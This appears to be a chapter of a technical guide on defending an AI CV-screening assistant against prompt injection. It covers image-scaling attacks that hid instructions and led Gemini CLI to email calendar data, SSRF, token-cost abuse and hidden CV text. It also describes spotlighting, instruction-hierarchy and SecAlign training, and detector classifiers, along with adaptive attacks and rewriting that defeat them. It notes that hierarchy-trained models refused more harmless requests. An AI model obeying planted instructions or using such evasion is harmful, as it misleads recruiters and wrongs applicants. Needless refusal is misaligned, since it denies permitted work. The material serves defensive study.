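A photo of a CV includes metadata, such as when and where it was taken. The application should remove this metadata, which can expose the candidate's location and can also contain free text. It should then decode the picture and save it as a new file, which OWASP recommends because it destroys malicious content injected into an image. Resaving does not remove words in the picture, so any text that a model or OCR program reads from an image needs the same untrusted label as text from a PDF.

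Many applications shrink large images before the model receives them, so the picture a person approves may also differ from the one the model sees. The security company Trail of Bits (2025) exploited this difference in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. A shrinking algorithm calculates each new pixel from several old ones and gives some of them more weight. The researchers adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels to make images that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once shrunk.

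In one demonstration, a user uploaded such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. This was possible because the assistant's connection to the automation service Zapier approved every tool call without user confirmation. The attack also worked on Google Assistant and several other products. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so the user had no chance to notice the text.

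Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images rather than shrinking them. If an application must transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive. A preview doesn't protect the CV assistant, because the candidate uploading the image may be the attacker. The application can instead resize the image itself, to dimensions that the model provider accepts unchanged, and run OCR on the result.

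In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how much the problem depends on image size. They made 300 images, 512 pixels wide, with instructions hidden in textures such as foliage or fabric. An attack succeeded if a model reported the text in a shrunken copy but not in the original. Average success across four commercial models was 58.75% when the copy was 64 pixels wide, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. A photo of a CV has to stay much larger than that to be legible, so this attack is a minor threat to the CV assistant. These figures also measure whether models read the instructions, not whether they obeyed them. In a separate test with web-browsing agents, about 4% took a harmful action, compared with about 2% for a simpler set of images.

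The same paper shows that generic cleaning does little against hidden text in images. Compression, blurring and three other transformations left attack success at 67% to 69%, compared with 68% with no defence. Zhao and colleagues got better results with a method similar to the PDF comparison. Their detector, ScaleGuard, reads an image at full size and in nine smaller versions, then rejects it if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. Attack success fell from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attackers had one round to adapt. ScaleGuard rejected none of 110 clean images, but it has to read every image ten times.

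### Links

When an application fetches a link supplied by a user, the company's server visits an address that a stranger has chosen. If the server can reach internal systems, the stranger may be able to reach them through it, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, in Mozilla's MDN documentation for web developers, gives the example of a service that fetches images from any address a user supplies. An outsider cannot open the company's internal pages directly, but can ask the service to fetch one and return it.

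Cloud servers are a particular concern because they can often request credentials from an internal address. A textbook chapter, *Server Side Request Forgery*, describes a breach in which an attacker obtained credentials this way and used them to take over more resources. It cites an analysis of the attack on the bank Capital One. SSRF had its own entry in OWASP's 2021 list of web application risks. The 2025 revision moved it into broken access control, the top category, according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025).

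OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) advises developers never to send a fetched response directly to the user. A language model can weaken this protection, because its summary of an internal page may reveal as much as the page itself. Even a failed request can reveal information, because according to MDN, error codes and response times can show an attacker what exists on the network.

OWASP prefers a list of permitted destinations and warns against a list of forbidden ones, because attackers can write an address in many ways that such a list will miss. The CV assistant could accept links only to a few portfolio services, which would prevent requests to internal systems even though strangers write the pages there. But that would exclude designers with their own websites. If the company wants to accept any public site, the network has to block internal addresses.

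The fetching service should run on a separate network with no route to internal systems, behind a firewall that blocks all traffic the service does not need. It should accept only HTTPS links, look up the IP address for the site's name, and refuse the link if that address is private or reserved. This last check still relies on a list of forbidden destinations, but it applies to the actual address of the connection, and the firewall blocks connections the check misses. The service must then connect to the address it checked. If it looks up the name again, the attacker's name server can return a public address for the check and an internal one for the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding.

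A permitted site can also redirect the service to a forbidden one. OWASP recommends disabling redirects, while MDN suggests checking each new address and limiting the number of redirects. MDN's approach suits the CV assistant better, because portfolio links often redirect for innocent reasons, such as a move to a new domain. Secure Code Warrior, a security training company, points out that redirects can also come from a page's HTML or JavaScript, and that a page can load an internal address in an embedded frame. An application that opens the page in a real browser, for instance to compare its visible and hidden text, therefore has to apply the same checks to every request the browser makes.

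The service that fetches links should carry no company cookies or passwords. It should stop after a few seconds or a few megabytes, counted after decompression, and save a copy so that later steps use the page it checked. The copy should be treated as another untrusted document, since it can contain hidden text just as a PDF can.

### Limits on tokens and cost

Companies usually pay model providers by the token, so an attacker can run up a company's bill without deceiving the model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) calls this "denial of wallet". Suppose an ordinary CV takes 2,000 tokens and someone submits 500 files of 100,000 tokens each. The company would pay for 50 million tokens instead of one million.

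A file size limit does not prevent overly long input, because a PDF of a few hundred kilobytes can contain a whole book. The application has to count tokens after conversion, including those for page images and fetched pages. If a CV is over the token limit, the application should send it to a person, because silently dropping the last pages could lower an honest applicant's score.

OWASP also recommends quotas, timeouts and limits on how many requests one source can make. Candidates have no accounts, so the CV assistant would have to count requests by email or network address, and a determined attacker can change both. A daily budget for each vacancy limits the loss, but an attacker can use it up to block everyone else. New CVs should therefore wait in a queue instead of failing when the budget runs out. Limits on repeated submissions also slow an attacker who keeps revising an injection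 until it works.

Planted text can also cause high costs, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list resource exhaustion among the goals of prompt injection. An instruction in a CV might make the model write an enormous answer or send an agent into a loop of tool calls. The application therefore needs to limit the output length and the number of tool calls for each CV, as well as the input.

### Why blocking known phrases fails

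David C advises against relying on searches for typical attack wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, because an attacker can always rephrase it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that changes of language, script, formatting or word boundaries can defeat a filter while preserving the meaning. Normalisation removes some of these variations, but it does not undo translation or polite rewording.

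The familiar wording, which tells the model to disregard its instructions, isn't always the most effective. Graves compared hidden requests that began this way with plain ones. The aggressive wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it in Claude Sonnet 4. A filter for aggressive phrases would therefore sometimes block the weaker attack and let the stronger one through.

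Test results can overstate how well phrase filters work. In the *CrackedPDFs* experiment, a simple model that only counted words scored perfectly on the test set, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it relied partly on marker words their own generator had inserted. A blocklist has the same weakness if its author tests it on the examples that inspired it. It also flags innocent people, since a security researcher's CV may quote phrases on the list. A match can justify a closer look, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the content is safe. Trained detectors generalise better than fixed phrases, but they can also be wrong.

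Validation works when developers can specify in advance what input is acceptable, as they can for dates, file formats and public network addresses. They cannot write a rule that separates a candidate's honest self-praise from a sentence meant to steer the model, because the difference lies in the writer's intention.

### One CV from upload to prompt

Suppose a candidate submits a two-page PDF with a link to an online portfolio. The CV assistant confirms that the file is a PDF within the size limit, gives it a random name and passes it to the isolated parser. The parser returns 640 words of text and two page images. OCR finds only about 590 of those words on the pages. The other 50 or so, in white type at the foot of page two, list cloud computing certificates. The application leaves them out of the text it sends to the model and shows them to the recruiter, who can ask the candidate about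 them.

Ordinary code, not the model, extracts the portfolio link and gives it to the fetching service. The service checks the link's address and the one it redirects to, and both are public. It saves the page, removes a run of invisible characters and finds no important difference between the page's text and its appearance. The CV and portfolio total 3,100 tokens, well under the limit.

The portfolio's "About" section also contains a sentence, in ordinary black type, telling anyone assessing the candidate to treat her as a leading expert. The sentence passes every check. It may be an attempt to influence the model, but a sincere testimonial from a former manager could use almost the same words.

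## Marking instructions and data inside the prompt

The portfolio sentence that calls the candidate a leading expert passed every check, so it will reach the model. The application can still mark the sentence as part of the candidate's documents rather than as an instruction. Any developer can do this through the wording and layout of the prompt. Developers who train the model can also train it to treat marked text as data, or change how it represents that text internally.

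### Warnings, delimiters and roles

The simplest method is to tell the model in the system prompt not to obey anything in the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) found in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that this warning made almost no difference with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Adding delimiters, which are symbols that show where the document begins and ends, roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%. They still advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can put them in the document to fake its end.

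Generating a new random delimiter for each call makes it much harder for an attacker to forge one. A delimiter of five characters, each picked from a set of 32, has 32⁵ (about 34 million) possible values, and a leaked prompt reveals only a delimiter that the application will not use again. However, a model can still follow an instruction inside an intact boundary.

Roles are delimiters that the model was trained on. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, advise developers to put the task in the system message and third-party text in a separate user message. For models trained to trust tool results least, the tool role is a better place for third-party text such as a CV. The application may need a dummy tool that only returns the document, which is how Chen and colleagues tested commercial models in *Meta-SecAlign*.

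Putting untrusted text in the wrong role can be worse than giving it no role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that providers deliberately train models to favour more privileged roles, and that ordinary training data reinforces this because models in recorded conversations almost always obey the system prompt. Text placed in a privileged role therefore gains influence. The example prompts that Hines and colleagues published in 2024 place the untrusted document in a system message, so a developer who copied them today would give a document such as a CV the highest privilege available.

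A well-written model library ensures that text inside one message cannot end that message and start another. Attackers can still write text that looks like a role marker, and *When Context Gets Root* cites an attack that used forged templates to make tool output seem more privileged.

### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues wanted a signal that runs through the whole document, not just its edges. They call their family of techniques spotlighting and consider delimiters the weakest of them. In datamarking, the application replaces every space in the document with an unusual character and explains this in the system prompt. In encoding, it converts the document into a format such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can read.

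The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with only a particular word. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. In question answering, the rate with datamarking was 8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for the stronger GPT-4. Encoding reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate further, to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering.

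Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tasks. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made decoding mistakes, though GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and only after checking performance on the intended task. For the CV assistant, a decoding error in a date or an employer's name would count against an innocent applicant.

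These early results come from 2023 models and variations on a single simple attack. The paper describes ways around the basic versions. If the marking only replaces spaces, an attacker can avoid it by writing text without spaces, so the application should insert marks at random points between tokens. A simple letter-substitution cipher is unsuitable for encoding because an attacker can write text that the cipher turns into a readable instruction. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence, later reached success rates above 95% against spotlighting in a study of twelve defences that Narisetty and colleagues summarise.

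It is also unclear whether spotlighting works for the intended reason. Google tested it on emails by inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the model ignores an injected instruction because the markers make it harder to recognise, not because the model has identified where the text came from. Google therefore expected the defence to work poorly in some languages, which matters to an employer who receives CVs in several languages.

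### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching the model which messages take priority. Their instruction hierarchy ranks system messages first, then user messages, then the model's earlier outputs, and tool results last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with those above it. For example, if a recruiter asks for a summary in Spanish, the model should write in Spanish. If an instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one or is unrelated to it, the model should ignore it, or refuse when it cannot otherwise continue.

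Training a model to do this takes examples of both cases. For compatible instructions, the researchers had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. They placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction when two instructions conflict. For tasks such as summarising, the researchers generated the right answers by running a model with an explicit warning to treat the text as data, and used GPT-4 to discard cases where the injection still worked. They then trained on those answers without the warning. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections that fooled the first, and trained the first to answer as though the injections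 were absent.

The version published in 2024 treats every instruction in a tool result as conflicting. This suits the CV assistant, which never needs to follow instructions in a CV, but not an agent that has to follow a manual it finds online.

OpenAI used the method to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. Robustness rose in all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also rose by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. Only describing the hierarchy in the system prompt helped far less. The trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed. OpenAI later deployed the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini.

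A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), trains models on a finer ranking of five levels. It weights each violation by severity, on the view that overriding a rule at the top, such as a platform's safety policy, is worse than overriding one near the bottom. Developers who rent a commercial model cannot add their own levels, so they benefit from this kind of training only by putting each piece of text in the right role.

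### StruQ and SecAlign

Two academic methods reduce the hierarchy to a single distinction between the prompt, which the model should obey, and the data, which it should not. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses CV screening as one example of the problem. StruQ, short for structured queries, combines ordinary code that formats the input with a model trained on that format.

The code separates prompt from data with tokens reserved for this purpose, and deletes any text in the data that would produce one. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one match can join the two halves of another.

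The training set starts from ordinary examples of an instruction, some data and a good response. Half stay as they are, to preserve the model's general ability. In a quarter, the researchers add an instruction from an unrelated example to the data. In the last quarter, they add a fake response first, as if the original task were finished, followed by the unrelated instruction. Examples with no data part stay unchanged. In every case the target is the response to the genuine instruction. If *x* is the whole input and *y*₊ the desired response, training minimises

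L = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*)

which rewards the model for giving the desired response a high probability.

Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against the two StruQ models. The strongest attack was an optimised one, in which a program uses the model's internal calculations to search for text that works. It succeeded 58% of the time against one model and 56% against the other, down from 97% and 99%.

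Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to the objective, which says what to answer but never what to avoid. A model can produce so many different responses that making one more likely barely affects the probability of another. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For a CV with a stray question about dinosaurs in it, the desired response *y*₊ is the summary and the undesired response *y*₋ is an answer about dinosaurs. The training objective comes from direct preference optimisation, a method developed to fit models to human preferences:

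L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the desired response becomes more likely than it was before training and the undesired one less likely. No person has to judge the responses, because each undesired response is the correct answer to the planted instruction.

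In the paper's tests, no hand-written attack worked on SecAlign models. The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time on one model and 8% on another, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ versions of the same models. But the tests mostly used a single planted request, to print a particular word.

### A harder test

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argued that a defence should be tested with more than one planted request and against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. They tested the published StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on two benchmarks. The first has seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, any of which can be the genuine task or the planted one. The second uses multiple-choice exam questions.

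Their measure, the attack success value, is the model's average score on the planted task, from 0 to 1. They also measured how well each model did its genuine task without an attack. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the seven language tasks and the second is for the exam questions.

| Model | Hand-written attack | Optimised attack | Optimised and adaptive | Score on genuine tasks |
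|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.34 |

StruQ gave no measurable protection against the adaptive attack, while SecAlign gave some on the language tasks and little on the exam questions. Both defenses also made the model worse at ordinary tasks, although the original papers reported little or no loss. Those papers compared each defended model's answers with those of an older, weaker model, so a model could lose quality and still win the comparison. When Jia and colleagues compared the answers with those of the undefended Llama model instead, a GPT-4 judge preferred StruQ's 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%.

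The optimised attacks are slow to run, so these figures come from only 50 cases on the first benchmark and 25 on the second. The attacks also require access to the model's weights, which an applicant sending a CV to a commercial model does not have. The hand-written attacks are closer to what that applicant could do, and both defences clearly helped against them.

The instruction hierarchy did badly even without an adaptive attack. Jia and colleagues measured attack success values of 0.68 and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini with the hand-written attack. The SecAlign paper reported 1% for the same model, but it used a simpler attack and its usual single request, and it delivered the data through a tool. A published rate is therefore not a reliable forecast for a different prompt or task.

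### Repairing SecAlign

The loss of ability was much larger in agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign recipe to Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, and the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when no attack was present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. One cause was that SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's request. In one example, it answered a user with an empty message.

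Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted text a new role called "input". In its training examples, about half of the planted instructions appear at the beginning of the data. The example responses come from the model itself before training, so the model does not have to learn another model's style along with the defence.

With these changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, more than the undefended model. This improvement was specific to this version of Llama, which had often failed to call its tools properly. Other models lost about one or two percentage points. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The model also became better at treating commands as text, correctly rewriting sentences that contained them 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. Such sentences are common in cover letters, which may ask the reader to contact a referee.

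An optimised attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and the paper states that prompt injection is not solved. The defence also assumes an honest user, so it offers no protection from a hostile recruiter. The paper cites newer work that trains directly against adaptive attacks and extends the approach to reasoning models. Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so a developer who can host a 70B model can use it without training anything. Developers who rent a model depend on whatever comparable training its provider has done.

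### Marking data in the embeddings

Even in a specially trained model, role markers take up only a few tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that their signal is likely to fade over a long document, and attach the role to every token instead. Their model learns one extra list of numbers for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. It adds the list for the token's role to the token's usual embedding:

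*e* = *E*[token] + *S*[role]

Wu and colleagues reported that average robustness improved by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

ASIDE has the same aim but rotates the embeddings of data, which adds no parameters to learn. It takes the embedding two numbers at a time and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), a quarter turn. When Zverev and colleagues trained both designs on the same ordinary examples, the rotation reduced average attack success from 45.6% to 28.1% on a benchmark based on StruQ's attacks, while the added embeddings made almost no difference. This casts doubt on the earlier gains from added embeddings, or at least on how far they carry over to other models and training data. Zverev and colleagues left out security training to isolate the effect of the rotation, so their rates are not comparable with SecAlign's.

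Marking embeddings is more resistant to forgery than marking the text because the application assigns each token's role. A forged delimiter in a CV receives the data embedding, like everything around it. This method requires changing the model's code and then fine-tuning the model, which can't be done through a commercial provider's ordinary interface.

### Laying out the CV assistant's prompt

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues note that some of these defences still keep the success rate of ordinary attacks low. Most of the hidden text found in real CVs is crude, and layout and datamarking require only a few lines of code and some extra tokens. The CV assistant should therefore use both, but its developer should not treat them as a reason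 to give the model a more dangerous tool.

The system message contains only text from the company: the task, the scoring criteria and the format of the summary. It also tells the model that candidates' documents arrive as tool results with a special character inserted throughout, that nothing in those documents can change the task or the criteria, and that statements in them are the candidate's own claims. The recruiter's typed request goes in the user message. The recruiter pastes any email from a candidate into a separate field, and the application treats it like a CV.

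Each document then arrives as its own tool result, under a reference number that the application generates, so the candidate's filename never appears. The application removes invisible characters and anything that imitates a role marker, and finally marks the text. It picks a few random characters from a range that Unicode reserves for private use, deletes any existing occurrences of them from the document, and inserts them as a mark at irregular intervals. Ordinary symbols would be a poor choice because a CV may mention C# or contain an email address. The portfolio page and any summary saved from an earlier vacancy also arrive as separate tool results.

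The sentence about the leading expert now reaches the model in the least trusted role, with marks inserted throughout it. If the marking works, the model will not treat the sentence as an instruction about how to score. It may still treat the claim that she is a leading expert as true, because the marks show only that the words came from her documents.

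## Screening inputs and outputs with classifiers

The marks in the "leading expert" sentence help only if the main model responds to them as intended. A developer can add a screening classifier, a separate trained model whose only job is to label content as allowed or not. It usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

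### Where to put a classifier

Microsoft supports checks at four points in agents built on Foundry, its platform for AI applications: the user's message, a tool call before it runs, the result the tool returns, and the final answer. In the CV assistant, the application delivers every document as a tool result, so a candidate's instruction would enter there, while a hostile recruiter's would enter through the user's message. A developer who screens only the recruiter's messages would therefore miss instructions in candidates' documents.

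Checks on tool calls and answers look for the effects of an attack, so they can work even if the attack itself went unnoticed. But when a model scores candidates, for example, a classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish a nine out of ten that a candidate earned from one that the candidate got by planting a request for it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes jailbreaks in which attackers got models to phrase harmful answers so that they looked innocent without the question. In response, Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two cases are too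 few to be sure of the difference.

A check may also fail to run where the developer expects it. According to Microsoft, Foundry's checks on tool calls and results take effect only for certain tools. If an agent has its own guardrail settings, they completely replace the model's, so a check enabled for the model may not run when the agent uses that model.

### The main kinds

The smallest classifiers detect only injections and jailbreaks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and labels text "benign" or "malicious". It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to split longer documents and scan each segment. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* defines "malicious" text as text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped an earlier label for text that might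 cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because it was too broad to be useful. This detector is not meant to catch the sentence about the leading expert, which doesn't try to override any instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes newer detectors, such as Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, that target untrusted content on its way to an agent.

Policy models are usually larger and check text against a list of forbidden content. Meta's Llama Guard, now at version 4, is one example. Cloudflare uses an older version to check its customers' requests. A comparable Microsoft filter rates text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. None of these categories covers a request for a high score. A developer can also turn a general-purpose model into a judge by describing in a prompt what it should look for.

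With a cloud filtering service, the provider runs the classifier. Microsoft's Prompt Shields separately checks the user's message for attacks and documents for hidden instructions. For each check, it reports whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked the content. Closed services like this are harder for outsiders to assess, and Liu's comparison of detectors leaves them out.

A probe reads the main model's internal activity instead of the text. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers *x* for every token, and the simplest probe turns that list into a probability of harm:

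*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ is the same function as in SecAlign's formula. The main model computes *x* anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a flag.

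Google uses probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. Averaging over a whole document dilutes a short harmful passage, so one of the paper's designs uses the highest-scoring token instead. Both companies built their probes to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the results do not show how well a probe would find a hidden instruction in a CV. Building a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which developers who rent a commercial model usually lack.

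### Thresholds and the base rate

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent content. The detection rate is the share of attacks the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent items it flags. Researchers often fix the false-alarm rate first, then measure detection. The experiments in *PVDetector* (2026) used thresholds that were low enough to be useful but flagged at most one of 100 harmless queries. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

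The share of flagged requests that are hostile also depends on how common attacks are (the base rate). Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are hostile. Its classifier catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,940 flags, only 950 are real, or 8.7%. In general, if π is the hostile share of requests, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

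π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 66%. Such low rates are possible in some settings. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, including both real attacks and false alarms.

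The example resembles the CV assistant's situation, since the hireEZ data suggest that fewer than one CV in a thousand contains hidden instructions. Splitting documents into segments makes false alarms more common. The candidate's CV and portfolio total 3,100 tokens, or at least seven segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the application would wrongly flag almost 7% of submissions this long. The developer should therefore set the threshold using whole submissions rather than segments.

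### What to do with a flag

If the application in the example blocked every flagged request, it would turn away more than ten innocent requests for each attack it stopped. That may be acceptable in a chat, where an honest user can rephrase, but a job applicant may never learn that a classifier blocked their CV. When false alarms are a problem, Microsoft suggests switching from "block" to "annotate", which records the flag but lets the request through.

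Asking for confirmation works only if the person asked is honest and understands the question. A recruiter can confirm an unusual request of their own, but asking a candidate whether their CV contains an attack is pointless. If nine in ten flags are false, reviewers will soon stop looking closely.

Reviewing all 10,940 flags would also take about 365 hours, at two minutes per flag. An application can log every flag but send only the most serious ones to a person, such as those with the highest scores or those where the model was about to use a sensitive tool.

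A flag can also trigger a more careful automatic check. Kramár and colleagues accept a probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and send the uncertain cases to a language model. Anthropic scans untrusted content entering its browser agent's prompt and adjusts the model's behaviour when the scan flags something.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the classifier is unavailable. During an outage, Cloudflare's service lets a request through unchecked if the customer has set the relevant hazard category to "flag". This keeps the application running, but an attacker who can overload the classifier could then bypass it.

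### Published detection rates

Meta reports that at a 1% false-alarm rate, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model detected 97.5% of attacks in English and the smaller one 88.7%. The test used Meta's private collection of direct jailbreaks, which look quite different from a sentence planted in a document.

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text agents receive from their tools. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer service simulation, without using a language model. The tool results contained no attacks, so any flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and counted any result that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

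The table's false-alarm figures use each detector's default threshold, while its detection figures use thresholds that give a 1% false-alarm rate on each benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms on AgentDojo results | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
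| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Agents usually need several tool results per task, so a detector that flags three results in ten can stop most tasks. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench results.

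PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its published training data include 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It was also trained on most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. It detected 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the ones absent from its training data, so training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training data that were checked.

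*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on synthetic CVs, some containing a message that claimed to come from the hiring side. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack but also flagged 41% of the clean CVs. The first version of Prompt Guard and another detector, PIShield, flagged no clean CVs but missed 42% and 45% of the attacks respectively. The test used only 100 CVs, so these figures are approximate, but Prompt Guard 2's false-alarm rate was far above its 0.6% on AgentDojo.

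In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 each caught fewer than half of the injections at a fixed threshold, and wrongly flagged 15% and 18% of harmless texts chosen to be difficult. Two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of those texts, so specialised training can make a detector flag too many harmless texts.

A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a new application. The company behind the CV assistant could run each detector it is considering on a few thousand old CVs, check a sample of the flags by hand, and choose a threshold from the results. Liu also advises developers to find out whether a detector was trained on the benchmark its maker quotes, and to prefer one trained on text similar to what their application handles.

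### What classifiers miss

A screening classifier is itself a model, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. Narisetty and colleagues cite OWASP's warning that guardrail models are open to injection, and give the example of Attention Tracker, a detector that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks in Jia and colleagues' exam-question test. Prompt Guard was among the twelve defences that adaptive attacks later broke. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which simple rewriting got attacks past commercial filters, including Microsoft's and Meta's, up to 100% of the time.

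Some attacks also contain nothing that looks dangerous. In Liu's tests on BIPIA, the hardest to detect were harmless requests unrelated to the user's task, like the question about crows in the SEP test. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but the next best detector caught 39% and the others 20% or less. Liu also asked two general-purpose models whether a tool result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. They caught 54% to 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, but on BIPIA one of them caught only 1% of injections that changed how the model did the user's own task, as a request for a high score does. The prompt asked about actions, and Liu did not test other wordings, so a better prompt might catch more.

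Topic classifiers can also miss a forbidden request when the same message contains a permitted one. Suppose the CV assistant accepts a message if a classifier answers yes to "Is this about recruitment?" A recruiter could ask for a summary of a CV and, in the same message, for help with something the company does not allow. Because part of the message is about recruitment, the classifier answers yes and both requests pass. The developer can have the classifier judge each request separately, or ask it whether any part of the message is outside the permitted topics.

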